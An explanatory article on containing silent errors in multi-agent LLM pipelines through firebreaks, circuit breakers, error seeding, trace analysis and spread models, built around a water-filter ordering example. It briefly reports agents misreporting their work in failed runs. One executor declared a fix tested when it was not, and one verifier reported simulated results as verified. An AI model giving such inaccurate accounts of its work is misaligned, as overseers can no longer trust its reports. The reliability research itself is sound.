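# Circuit breakers and firebreaks for limiting error propagation in agentic AI pipelines

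## What circuit breakers and firebreaks do in a pipeline of AI models

Circuit breakers and firebreaks are safeguards that limit how far a mistake can spread when several AI models work on one task and pass results to each other. A firebreak is a standing limit built into the pipeline's structure, such as a rule that two models never exchange messages. A circuit breaker cuts off a component once a measured signal, such as its rate of failed calls, crosses a set threshold. Engineers borrowed both ideas from older fields, and both need some adapting because language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) can be wrong without any visible failure.

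### One misread figure

A hypothetical retailer reorders stock with five *agents*, which are language models that have each been given a role, a set of instructions and sometimes tools, such as access to an ordering system. The first agent reads the monthly sales report, which lists 1,400 water filters sold, and records 14,000. The second forecasts sales of 42,000 over the next three months instead of 4,200. The third subtracts the 1,200 filters in the warehouse and recommends buying 40,800 rather than 3,000. The fourth picks a supplier that gives discounts on very large orders and drafts the purchase order, and the fifth sends it.

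The five agents form a *pipeline* because later steps use the output of earlier ones. (Repeated calls to a single model can form a pipeline too.) The pipeline's *topology* is the pattern of which agents can send output to which others. Here it is a chain with four one-way links. A *handoff*, or hop, occurs when one agent's output becomes another agent's input, so the wrong figure went through four handoffs on its way to the supplier.

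An agent has *adopted* an error when it uses the false claim as true, whether it repeats the claim or only builds on it. Receiving the claim does not count. The fourth agent adopted the 14,000 figure because its choice of supplier depends on it, even though the purchase order never mentions the number. An error's *reach* is the share of agents that have adopted it. All five agents adopted this error, so its reach was 100%. If the third agent had compared the forecast with last year's sales and refused to go on, only two of the five agents would have adopted the error, and its reach would have been 40%.

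Misreadings of this kind occur in practice. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the point where each went wrong, usually several steps before the failure became visible. Misread or overlooked observations started 11% of the failures, behind wrong decisions (42%) and fabricated facts or results (26%). Errors commonly spread in the same order as the filters: an agent formed a false belief, sent it to another agent, and an action followed from it. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did the labelling, and the team has no agreement figures from human annotators, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also lists misread tool output as a type of failure.

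### Loud faults and silent errors

Ordinary software has good defences against faults such as timeouts, crashed tools and replies in the wrong format, because these produce a technical signal. A programmer can write an exception handler, which is code that catches the signal and then retries, switches to a backup or stops. If the first agent had returned the word "unknown" where the next step needs a number, a format check would have caught it at the first handoff.

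But 14,000 is a whole number in the right field, and it passes every test of that sort. It is a *silent error*, a wrong output that is well formed and raises no technical fault. Wang and colleagues explain that a check can confirm that a stored item is intact, but that whether the item is correct depends on where it came from and what it means. No exception occurs, so the pipeline never runs the exception handler or the retry that might have produced a better reading.

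Later agents do not supply the missing signal either. *Dittany* (2026), which proposes a way to repair failed multi-agent runs, describes how an agent can receive a plausible but poorly supported result and produce well-formed work that relies on it without verification. The forecast of 42,000 is an example. If anything, it makes the error harder to see, because the reader now has a reasoned forecast instead of a single number to compare with the report.

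In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly and sorted the failures by type. About 75% were silent, meaning that the system returned something plausible but unusable. Incomplete or underspecified answers made up 48% of all failures, while wrong facts or names, the category closest to the misread figure, made up only 28%. Exceptions and timeouts, the usual targets of exception handling, together made up about 8%. Most of the remainder were empty answers, which a simple check can catch. Language models did the sorting here as well, and different models often disagreed about the type of failure.

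Those figures are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a run contains a silent error. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of security-related programming tasks across seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, or about 17%. It also traced security omissions from one pipeline stage into later ones.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, analysed 385 faults from the public records of 40 software projects and found mainly technical problems, with mismatched data formats as the most common root cause (28%). This probably reflects what gets reported more than how the systems fail, since people can only report faults they notice. Some of the 145 practitioners surveyed for the study suggested adding failures of meaning to the list of faults.

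A fault that produces an error message can also turn into a silent error later in the pipeline. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents such a case in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. One malformed character in a scraped text cut a request short, and the server returned an "HTTP 400" error. A logging function wrote the error message into the same channel as the data, so it ended up in a cache of research notes. A second model, which looked for themes in the notes, then wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The system sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest, and every automated test passed. The most important repair was a single redirection that kept diagnostic messages out of the data channel.

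Wu estimates that a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures in his records. He counted only incidents that the automated checks had missed, and his records cover one system with one operator, so the percentage will not carry over to other pipelines. The failure mechanism might well occur in them, since it requires only that a model receive an error message as if it were ordinary text.

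### The compounding sum and what it leaves out

Discussions of long pipelines often start from a short calculation. Suppose that each of the five agents does its own step correctly 95% of the time. The chance that all five do so is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

so about 23% of runs contain at least one mistake. In general, *n* steps with accuracy *p* succeed with probability *pⁿ*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to make a more hopeful point, which is that small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. At 95% per step the chance of success drops below one half after 14 steps. At 99% it takes 69.

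The formula is easy to apply but hard to confirm. For example, *Less Is More* (2026) uses it to explain a tool-using agent's poor scores: 90% accuracy per step over about five steps gives roughly 59%. The paper notes that it did not isolate this explanation experimentally. The formula also depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail.

The calculation assumes that each agent's mistakes are unrelated to the others'. If all five agents instead get the same 5% of sales reports wrong, such as the badly scanned ones, then the whole pipeline is right 95% of the time, just like each agent.

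*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption directly. The team, at the software company Postman, gave 19 models tasks built from up to 20 linked subtasks on simulated web services, with a single agent doing each task. Multiplying the success rates on the individual subtasks predicted that 41% of the 20-subtask runs would succeed, but 74% did. (Both figures exclude two groups of tasks in which no model passed many of the chains.) The team suggests two explanations, that a model that handles the early parts of a task tends to handle the later ones, and that the grading did not check every intermediate step. The subtasks were also only loosely connected, and successful runs typically completed all 20 with 14 calls. The result is therefore good evidence against forecasting success by multiplying the rates, but it does not show that errors do little harm in a tightly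 linked chain like the filter order.

**No correction.** If later agents repaired half of all mistakes, the five-step figure would rise from 77% to about 88% (0.975⁵). It is doubtful that they would. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models relying only on their own judgement do not reliably improve their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. More capable models do not necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. In one comparison described in the survey, a model with 66% accuracy corrected 27% of its own errors, while one with 94% accuracy corrected 17%. An agent that sees the figure 14,000 without the sales report likewise has nothing outside the message to check it against.

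Not every mistake changes the final order. If only one in five does, the chance of a sound order is about 95% (0.99⁵), even though the agents make mistakes as often as before.

A more basic mismatch is that the sum adds up fresh errors, with a new chance of one at every step, while the filter order contained one error that four more agents passed on or acted on. The forecast, the subtraction and the choice of supplier were all reasonable given a figure of 14,000, and flawless agents in the last four positions could have placed the same order. Better models in those positions would reduce fresh errors but might do nothing about this one. The agreement of all five agents doesn't make the figure more reliable, because it comes from one reading of one report.

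Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. Agents kept and reused faulty information in 74 of them, and a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure in 34. Firebreaks and circuit breakers mainly address reuse, which was the more common pattern, at least among failed runs.

### Where the two terms come from

An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when too much of it flows, before the wiring overheats. Michael Nygard popularised the software version in his 2007 book *Release It!* (reviewed in Oldwood, 2014). When a program calls a remote service that has stopped responding, it waits, and if many programs wait at once, they can run out of resources and fail too. A software breaker wraps the call and counts failures. In the example in *Circuit Breaker*, a widely read account (Fowler, 2014), the breaker trips after five timeouts in a row. Further calls then return an error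 immediately, without reaching the service, until a later trial call succeeds.

In Fowler's code, every successful call resets the failure count to zero. This matters for language models because a wrong answer can count as a success. If the retailer put this breaker around its first agent, the misread figure "14,000" would arrive on time and in the right format, so the breaker would record a success and clear its count of earlier timeouts.

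Stock exchanges also call their trading halts circuit breakers. US exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. This is in some ways the closer parallel to a circuit breaker in an AI pipeline, because a measurement of the market triggers the halt while the exchange's computers are working normally.

A firebreak is a strip of land that foresters clear of anything that burns. They clear it before a fire starts, and it works the same way whether or not anyone has seen smoke. It takes up land all year, and a strong wind can carry embers across it.

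Following these origins, **a firebreak works without detecting an error, whereas a circuit breaker needs a signal.** The retailer could build a firebreak by having the fourth agent read the sales report itself and accept only the product's name from the earlier agents. The figure 14,000 could then not pass from those agents to the purchase order, even if nobody had noticed it was wrong. However, every report would have to be read a second time, and the firebreak would block correct figures as well as false ones. The fourth agent could also misread the report.

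A circuit breaker for the same pipeline might stop accepting the first agent's output once three of its last twenty figures differ from the warehouse records by more than half. The pipeline runs normally until then. However, the breaker depends on someone having found a measurable signal that changes when silent errors occur, and a single misread filter count would not trip it.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) uses "circuit breakers" in a different sense, for a training method that interrupts harmful representations inside a single model.

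### The order of work

In *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on the reliability of agents, Xing and Lin (2025) warn that a small early misreading can cascade without the user noticing. They propose mapping dependencies, adding checkpoints, and building in interrupts and rollback. They support these measures with argument rather than an experiment, but the measures fit into a practical sequence, since some have to come before others.

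1. **Measure.** The retailer plants a known false figure, an *error seed*, in a test run and records which agents adopt it.
2. **Calculate.** The measured adoption rates show whether such an error is likely to die out or spread.
3. **Wire.** The designer decides which agents may exchange messages at all. This comes early because it works on errors that nobody can yet detect.
4. **Restrict handoffs.** For the links that remain, the designer decides what may cross, for example a product name but no free text.
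5. **Check.** A *gate* at a handoff can block, return or alter a message before the next agent reads it. One that compares 14,000 with the original report has a real chance of stopping it.
6. **Halt.** Circuit breakers stop a component whose measured behaviour has crossed a limit.
7. **Undo.** *Rollback* returns the pipeline to a state before the error and redoes the steps that depended on it. If the fifth agent has already sent the order, someone also has to call the supplier and cancel 40,800 water filters.

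## Measuring where errors enter and how far they travel

To contain errors, a designer first needs to know which agents introduce them and which pass them on. Designers can read the records of failed runs to find where real errors began, but they can't learn from those records how often agents resist an error, because the runs in which agents did so mostly succeeded and are not in the sample. They can measure that rate by planting known errors, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

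### Reading a failed run backwards

A trace is the record of a run, listing the agents' messages, their tool calls and the results. Someone reading the trace starts at the symptom, the step where the pipeline delivers a wrong result or gives up, and looks for the earlier statement or action that this step relied on. The reader repeats this until reaching the origin, a step that went wrong even though nothing before it had. The reader then works forward from the origin, marking every reuse of the error, any evidence that contradicted it, and any agent that noticed it.

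Wang and colleagues analyze a published example in which HyperAgent, a system where a planner directs several other agents, had to fix a bug in a plotting library. The planner ended the run by stating that the fix "has been tested", relying on a report from the executor, the agent that runs code. The executor had declared the bug resolved, but the last line of its report described the output as only an example. The test script had opened a window that someone needed to operate by hand and had printed nothing except a message about fonts, so the fix was never tested. The false belief began in the handoff from executor to planner, where real and hypothetical output arrived together and the caveat was lost.

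The team wrote a protocol with 38 fields, and Claude filled it in for each of their 95 failed runs after reading the full trace. Claude had to cite a line in the trace for every step it named, so that a person could check it.

Errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run. The faulty information then made a median of five recorded hops (range two to eight) before the symptom appeared. A hop here is any reuse of the faulty information, including by the same agent, so five hops may involve fewer than five handoffs. Errors usually passed from a belief to another agent and then to an action, as with the water filters. Only 10 of the 95 errors stayed within one kind of state, such as an agent's own notes. A check on the final output would therefore typically come after several steps had built on the error.

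Humans labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which allows a partial check on Claude's work. The step Claude identified as the error's origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the assumption that the labelled step acted on, and later in 11.

The two systems that supplied most of the runs failed in different ways. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code, the median failure took 18 steps to go from origin to symptom, and only 7% of failures began with a fabricated fact. In CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of named experts, the median was five steps, and 39% of failures began with a fabrication. In another 20%, the manager had given the team a garbled or substituted task, so the experts never saw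 the real question. A check on the manager's first message would be useful for CaptainAgent but might catch nothing in Magentic-One. A designer would probably have to read traces from the system in question to know this.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were simulated and still reported the results as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty information. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the belief that had undermined the old one.

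Claude also judged which controls could have observed each error and reached the faulty information, and which of them was the most direct.

| Control | Could have reached the error (of 95 runs) | Most direct control |
|---|---:|---:|
| A separate model that reads evidence the agent did not use | 70 | 11 |
| Goals, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking a belief against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
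| A rule that ends or escalates a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

These are judgements about traces, and nobody has rerun the pipelines with the controls in place. The high figure for a separate model is especially uncertain, because agents in these same runs often had the contradicting evidence and ignored it, and a second model might do so too. The figure for checkpoints is probably low because a checkpoint can't detect anything by itself. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs if something had triggered it. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

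A text search, which did not depend on Claude, found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One failures in the source collection. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25. Anyone who reads traces should count such endings separately to avoid blaming the pipeline's agents for a software fault.

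A model that labels failures in traces also does better when given the topology, meaning how the agents are connected. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a small model to assign up to 14 types of failure to 851 traces. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.173 from the trace alone and 0.350 with the topology. The small model also received the usual frequency of each failure type under that topology, so some of the gain may come from better guesses about which failures are common. A larger model gained much less, from 0.372 to 0.399. Even the best of these scores is low enough that a person should read a sample of the same traces.

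### Planting an error and comparing runs

Seeding works in the other direction, from a known origin to unknown consequences. In the retailer's pipeline it would go as follows.

1. The tester picks sales reports that the pipeline normally handles correctly, and one false value for each, such as 14,000 for 1,400.
2. The tester picks the place where the error enters, here the first agent's output, and plants only one error per run.
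3. The pipeline runs up to that place and the tester saves its state. One copy continues with 1,400 and another with 14,000. The models, prompts, tools and budget stay the same.
4. A scorer marks, for every agent in both copies, whether the agent adopted the false figure.
5. The tester subtracts the clean result from the seeded one and repeats the comparison over many reports.

If the forecasting agent relies on an inflated figure in 70% of seeded runs and 4% of clean ones, the seed accounts for 66 percentage points. Without the clean runs, the tester would attribute all 70 points to the seed. The clean runs also show how often the pipeline produces a bad order for reasons unrelated to the seed.

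*Aegis* (2025) plants errors automatically. It starts from successful runs made with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero (the setting that minimises random variation in a model's output). A second model then alters what an agent reads or replaces what it wrote. No one needs to annotate where an error originated, because the program that planted it has a record of the location.

Fixed settings make pairs easier to compare, but they hide the variation of a live pipeline. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) accounts for this variation by repeating each of its 218 tasks, with 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 runs in which two bits of the model's weights are flipped. The spread among a task's clean runs provides a baseline for judging its faulty runs.

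Besides false figures, Wang and colleagues suggest stale replies and omitted messages as seeded errors. They advise testers to assign the seeded and clean conditions at random.

### Deciding whether an agent adopted the error

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) represents adoption as a yes-or-no variable for each agent in each round of a conversation. That variable is hard to set. The obvious method, searching each output for "14,000", produces both false positives and false negatives.

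Searching for an error's original text misses errors that have changed form. In an example from *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), an analyst agent receives a fabricated figure and calculates "an 8.3% YoY increase" from it. The percentage is false, but it doesn't contain the original text. A search would miss the retailer's forecast of 42,000 and recommended purchase of 40,800 for the same reason. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) splits outputs into individual claims and follows each one from agent to agent, which gives a scorer more information than a search string does.

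A text search for the error also counts agents that mention it only to reject it. If the third agent writes "the first agent reports 14,000, but last year's figure was 1,300", the search finds 14,000 even though the agent has not adopted it. A model used as a scorer can make the same mistake. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) describes how this happened in his own work and withdraws his earlier conclusion.

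In Rodrigues's experiment, three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. When every agent received the others' full output, the share of facts that a judge model marked as contradicted rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked like contagion. Rodrigues then had three models from different companies relabel the 1,832 saved outputs by whether, for each fact, the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed it to someone else, asserted the correct value, or did not address the fact. Sharing full outputs still raised the rate of mentioning a wrong value by about 20 percentage points, but it changed the rate of asserting one as the agent's own by −2 points (95% confidence interval −4.6 to +0.4). Of the 50 teammate outputs he examined most closely, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source, and one gave the correct destination.

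The result does not show that agents generally resist their teammates' errors. The prompts told these agents to flag discrepancies, only ten of the trials with full sharing entered the main comparison, and no person has yet validated the labels. When a different model was used for the agents, 2 of 40 outputs asserted the wrong destination. The lesson for measurement is more secure. A topology that shows agents more of each other's work will produce more mentions of any error, so counting mentions makes that topology look worse even if no agent has adopted the error.

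Those four labels still miss cases where an agent acts on the error without stating it. The agent that chose a bulk supplier because of the 14,000 never mentioned a number, so its output would be labeled "not addressed". To catch such cases, the tester can work out beforehand what the pipeline should produce if its agents accept the seed. It should forecast about 42,000, recommend about 40,800, and prefer the supplier with bulk discounts. The scorer then compares each agent's output with the results expected with and without the seed. This is easier with a large error, because a seed of 1,410 would change the forecast by only 30 filters, which could be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. But agents are more likely to notice a large error, so a trial that uses only large seeds may underestimate how far small ones travel.

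### Predicting the whole pipeline from its parts

Planting errors at every possible place in every possible arrangement of agents soon requires a great many runs. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), which measures each agent separately and uses the results to calculate how the whole pipeline will behave.

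REPA compares two runs of the same question, one with an altered input and one without. A scoring model, called the observer, rates from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs. It gives separate ratings for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.

The team uses these ratings to estimate two things for each agent. The first is how changes in the messages the agent receives affect its total input. A false sentence, for example, matters less if it arrives with four pages of correct material. The second is how a change in total input affects the agent's output, and at this step the agent can dampen or amplify an error.

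Suppose that three agents are connected so that the first sends its output to the second and third, and the second also sends its output to the third. With only one kind of error and made-up coefficients, the calculation runs like this:

- The seed changes the first agent's output by 0.60.
- Half of that reaches the second agent's input (0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30), and the agent passes on 80% of it, so its output changes by 0.24.
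- The third agent's input changes by 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.36. It passes on 90%, so the final output changes by about 0.32.

Two thirds of the final change came over the direct link from the first agent and one third by way of the second, so a designer could compare the effect of cutting either link before building anything. The full model replaces each coefficient with a matrix, because one kind of error can lead to another. Its prediction for all the agents' outputs is

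x̂ = (I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) M B z.

Here *z* is the measured change at the source, *B* describes how it enters the agents' inputs, and *M* describes how the agents respond. *W* carries a change through one handoff and the next agent's response, and *L* is the number of handoffs on the longest path. The term *Wᵏ* contains the effects that travelled through exactly *k* handoffs. If agents send work back for revision, REPA treats each round as a new set of agents, so the sum still has a finite number of terms.

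Because the terms are only added and no coefficient can be negative, more incoming error never reduces outgoing error. The equations can describe an agent that dampens errors in general, but not one that notices a problem because two of its messages disagree, a behaviour designers would want.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with three Qwen models (open models from the Chinese company Alibaba) in six workflows:

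- sequential, where each agent passes its work to the next
- parallel voting
- debate
- hierarchical, with agents at different levels
- feedback, with a limited number of revision rounds
- mesh, where agents are densely linked to each other

The main tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The team also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark with 150 questions in each of ten settings.

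REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 means that the predicted order of the test conditions was exactly right. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one and skips the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than direct regression at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.25 to 0.26. On the ten benchmark settings, its average rank correlation was 0.81, but its average error ranged from 0.02 (for questions about DNA) to 0.49. It seems reasonable to use such a model to choose which arrangements to test first, but not to promise a leak rate.

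Workflows differed widely in how much accuracy they lost. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model received a factual error in the shared task input, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback workflow. The loss also depended heavily on where the error entered. Averaged over the six workflows, false information lowered the three models' accuracy by 16 to 27 points when it was in the shared input, and by roughly 2 to 4 points when it went to a single agent. Much of the larger loss probably came from several agents reading the same false text directly, rather than from errors spreading between them. Restricting messages between agents would do little to prevent that part of the loss.

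The team then used REPA's estimates to choose one agent in each workflow and gave it retrieved documents. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that providers bill for). It was also more accurate, and used fewer tokens, than giving the documents to the agents at the start of the workflow. Giving them to every agent used far more tokens, and was slightly more accurate for one model, slightly less accurate for another and clearly more accurate for the third. The questions in this test contained no planted errors, so the gain shows that REPA can find a good place to add evidence, but not how well that evidence would stop an error that is already spreading.

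### How many runs a trial needs

A leak is a seeded run in which the error gets past the point that should have stopped it, for example into the purchase order. Suppose that the retailer makes 60 seeded runs and sees none. If the true leak rate were 5%, the chance of 60 runs without a leak would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

About 60 runs without a leak would be unlikely if the true leak rate were just under 5%, but not unlikely enough to rule out that rate at the usual 95% confidence level. When no run leaks, the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a leak.

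Comparing two versions of a pipeline takes more runs. For leak rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number needed in each arm (the group of runs for one version) is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To tell 10% from 5%:

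n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

A larger effect takes far fewer runs to detect. Telling 30% from 10%, for example, takes about 60 runs per arm. A small team may do well to look for large differences first and accept that it can't yet measure small ones.

Both calculations assume independent runs, but ten runs on the same sales report are not independent. Wang and colleagues recommend treating each task as a cluster in the statistics. If the 60 runs came from six reports with ten runs each, and runs on the same report had a correlation of 0.2, they would carry about as much information as 21 independent runs. Zero leaks would then be compatible with a true leak rate of about 13%. It is usually better to spend the budget on more reports with fewer runs each, and running both versions on the same reports removes some of the variation from the comparison.

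Yu and colleagues settled on about 100 measurements per agent to estimate REPA's coefficients. The uncertainty was then roughly a fifth of what it was with five measurements, and another 50 measurements reduced it only slightly.

### What else to record

A pipeline that refuses every order has a leak rate of zero, so the tester needs several other measures from the same runs to show when a low rate comes from refusing too many orders.

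| Measure | How to record it | Example from the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean runs | Share of unseeded runs with a correct result | A new instruction to distrust figures makes the forecasts worse |
| Usable completion | Share of runs whose result is free of the seed and fit for use | The order omits the false figure but also the delivery address |
| False stops | Share of clean runs that a safeguard halts or sends back | A real jump in sales looks like a misreading |
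| Tokens | Total per run, including retries and checks | A second reading of every report doubles the bill |
| Delay | Time from start to result, including human review | The order misses the supplier's daily deadline |

False stops can easily outweigh the benefit of a safeguard, because most real runs contain no error to catch. A safeguard might cut leaks from 40% to 5% of seeded runs but also halt 20% of clean ones. If 20 of every 1,000 real runs contain the kind of error that was seeded, the safeguard prevents seven bad orders and interrupts 196 good runs. The leak rate alone would not show this tradeoff, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what a bad order costs.

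Token use matters even when the result is right. Wang and colleagues report that agents in the experiment with flipped bits often recovered and finished the task, but at a higher cost. They recommend reporting the cost per success, which is the total spent on all runs, including failures and human review, divided by the number of successful runs.

### Scorers, seeds and model versions

Most of these measurements depend on one model scoring another, and modest scoring errors can distort them badly. If a scorer recognises 90% of real leaks and wrongly reports a leak in 5% of the other runs, a true rate of 5% appears as about 9%, and a true rate of 10% as 13.5%. The measured gap between the two versions shrinks, so the trial needs about 870 runs per arm instead of 430. Extra runs make the wrong answer look more certain if the scorer's mistakes are more common in one arm, as they were for Rodrigues.

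Agreement between models is some evidence that their ratings are right, but models can make the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues compared their observer with two stronger models and found agreement of 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucinations, where 1 is perfect. The observer ratings used for the main predictions came from a different protocol, in which the observer also received information about the planted error and was told not to treat that information as evidence. It is safer to have people label a random sample of outputs from both arms, without knowing which runs were seeded, and to use their labels to correct the rates.

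Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to recognise artificial mistakes in multiplication and Sudoku. They then cut off a solution just after its first mistake and had the model continue. One model recognised 94% of artificial Sudoku mistakes but only 8% of those a model had made by itself. Another dropped from 83% to 20% on multiplication, even though the team's error generator could reproduce more than 95% of the natural multiplication mistakes exactly. The models had one to two billion parameters and the experiment was about training, so the size of the drop may not carry over to larger agents. The result is still a good reason to distrust a safeguard tested only on invented errors. Traces of failed runs are better test material,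 and the retailer could base its planted errors on figures the first agent has misread.

Finally, a measured rate applies only to the configuration tested. Yu and colleagues used three models from one family, and nobody has shown that their coefficients hold for other models. A model's name may not identify its exact version, and Rodrigues notes that the service he used refers to models by aliases that do not record it. Testers should therefore save the version (where the provider reveals it), prompts, tools and memory settings, and repeat at least a small seeded trial whenever one of them changes.

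## Calculating whether an error will die out or spread

A seeded trial measures how often one agent adopts an error from another. To predict whether an error will spread through a whole pipeline, a designer has to combine these rates with the pipeline's topology. Researchers have mostly used the mathematics of epidemics for this, in which an infection spreads when each case causes more than one new case on average. The same reasoning applies to a false claim among agents that keep exchanging messages, but it works poorly for pipelines that pass work forward once and stop, such as the retailer's.

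### A model with two rates

The model in *From Spark to Fire* follows a single false claim through a series of rounds. In each round, every agent reads the latest output of the agents linked to it and writes a new output. Two numbers describe the agents:

- β (beta) is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it on over one link in one round.
- δ (delta) is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, for example because it corrects itself or checks an outside source.

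A table of zeros and ones, the matrix *A*, describes the topology. Its entry *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if agent *i* reads the output of agent *j*, and 0 if it does not. If *sᵢ(t)* is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, then the probability in the next round is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))].

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim but picked it up from at least one other agent. The product ∏ is the chance that none of the other agents passes the claim on, assuming their attempts are independent.

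Suppose β is 0.1, δ is 0.3, and an agent holds the claim with probability 0.2. It reads two other agents, one that certainly holds the claim and one that holds it with probability 0.5. The chance that neither passes it on is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the chance that at least one does is 0.145. The agent's new probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.145, or about 0.26.

### The condition for early growth

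While a claim is new, few agents hold it, and an agent rarely gets it from two others at once. The update rule then simplifies to multiplication by a fixed matrix, and the expected number of agents holding the claim eventually changes by about the same factor every round:

growth factor = 1 − δ + β ρ(A).

The claim spreads at first if this factor is above 1, that is, if **β × ρ(A) is greater than δ**.

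The quantity ρ(A) is the *spectral radius* of the matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The mathematics paper *Polynomials with core entropy zero* (2022) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of routes a message could take grows with each additional link, once the routes are long. This count includes routes that visit the same agent repeatedly.

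With six agents in a two-way ring, a route can always continue in two directions, so the spectral radius is 2. In a complete graph, where every agent reads every other agent, it can continue in five, so the radius is 5. In a two-way star with one hub and five other agents, a route has five possible next steps from the hub and one from any other agent. The number of routes therefore grows fivefold every two steps, so the radius is √5, or about 2.24.

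If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, the ring has a growth factor of 0.7 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.9. An error planted in one agent fades, and after ten rounds an average of about 0.35 agents still hold it. The complete graph has a growth factor of 0.7 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.2, so the average number of agents holding the same error initially grows by 20% per round.

An error can spread without every agent ending up with it. Growth slows as fewer agents are left to adopt the error, and under the full update rule the share of agents holding it settles at about 36% in the complete graph, or roughly two of the six. The error can also disappear by luck, with an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.9⁵) in the first round that the seeded agent drops the claim and none of the other five picks it up.

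With these rates, the error fades if the spectral radius is below δ/β = 3. A designer could therefore make the error fade by limiting each agent to two links, or by keeping the complete graph and bringing β below 0.06 or δ above 0.5.

### Why the condition fails for a chain

In a one-way chain, every route ends at the last agent, so there are no long routes to count and the spectral radius is 0. *A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)* (2026) proves that the spectral radius is 0 for any graph without loops. The growth factor is then 1 − δ, and the condition predicts that errors fade whatever the value of β, even if β is 1 and every agent adopts everything it reads.

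This is correct as a statement about the long run, since a claim can't circulate in a chain. But an error only has to travel down the chain once to do its damage. If each of four links gets one attempt and β is 0.92, the error reaches the fifth agent with probability

0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.72.

The same limitation appears in research on other kinds of networks. *How directed is a directed network?* (2020) uses the spectral radius to determine whether activity eventually grows or decays, and *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems* (2017) describes strongly one-way networks in which activity grows temporarily before it decays. This could happen in a pipeline where one agent broadcasts to twenty others and none of them reply. The spectral radius is 0, but at β = 0.5 an error in the broadcast reaches about ten agents in one round, and if the task ends there, the later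 decay makes no difference.

*Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) proves that a graph's spectral radius is 0 if it has no loops, 1 if it has loops that do not overlap, and above 1 if its loops overlap. If the retailer let the fourth agent return its draft order to the third for revision, the radius would rise from 0 to 1. An error could then keep passing between those two agents only if β exceeded δ.

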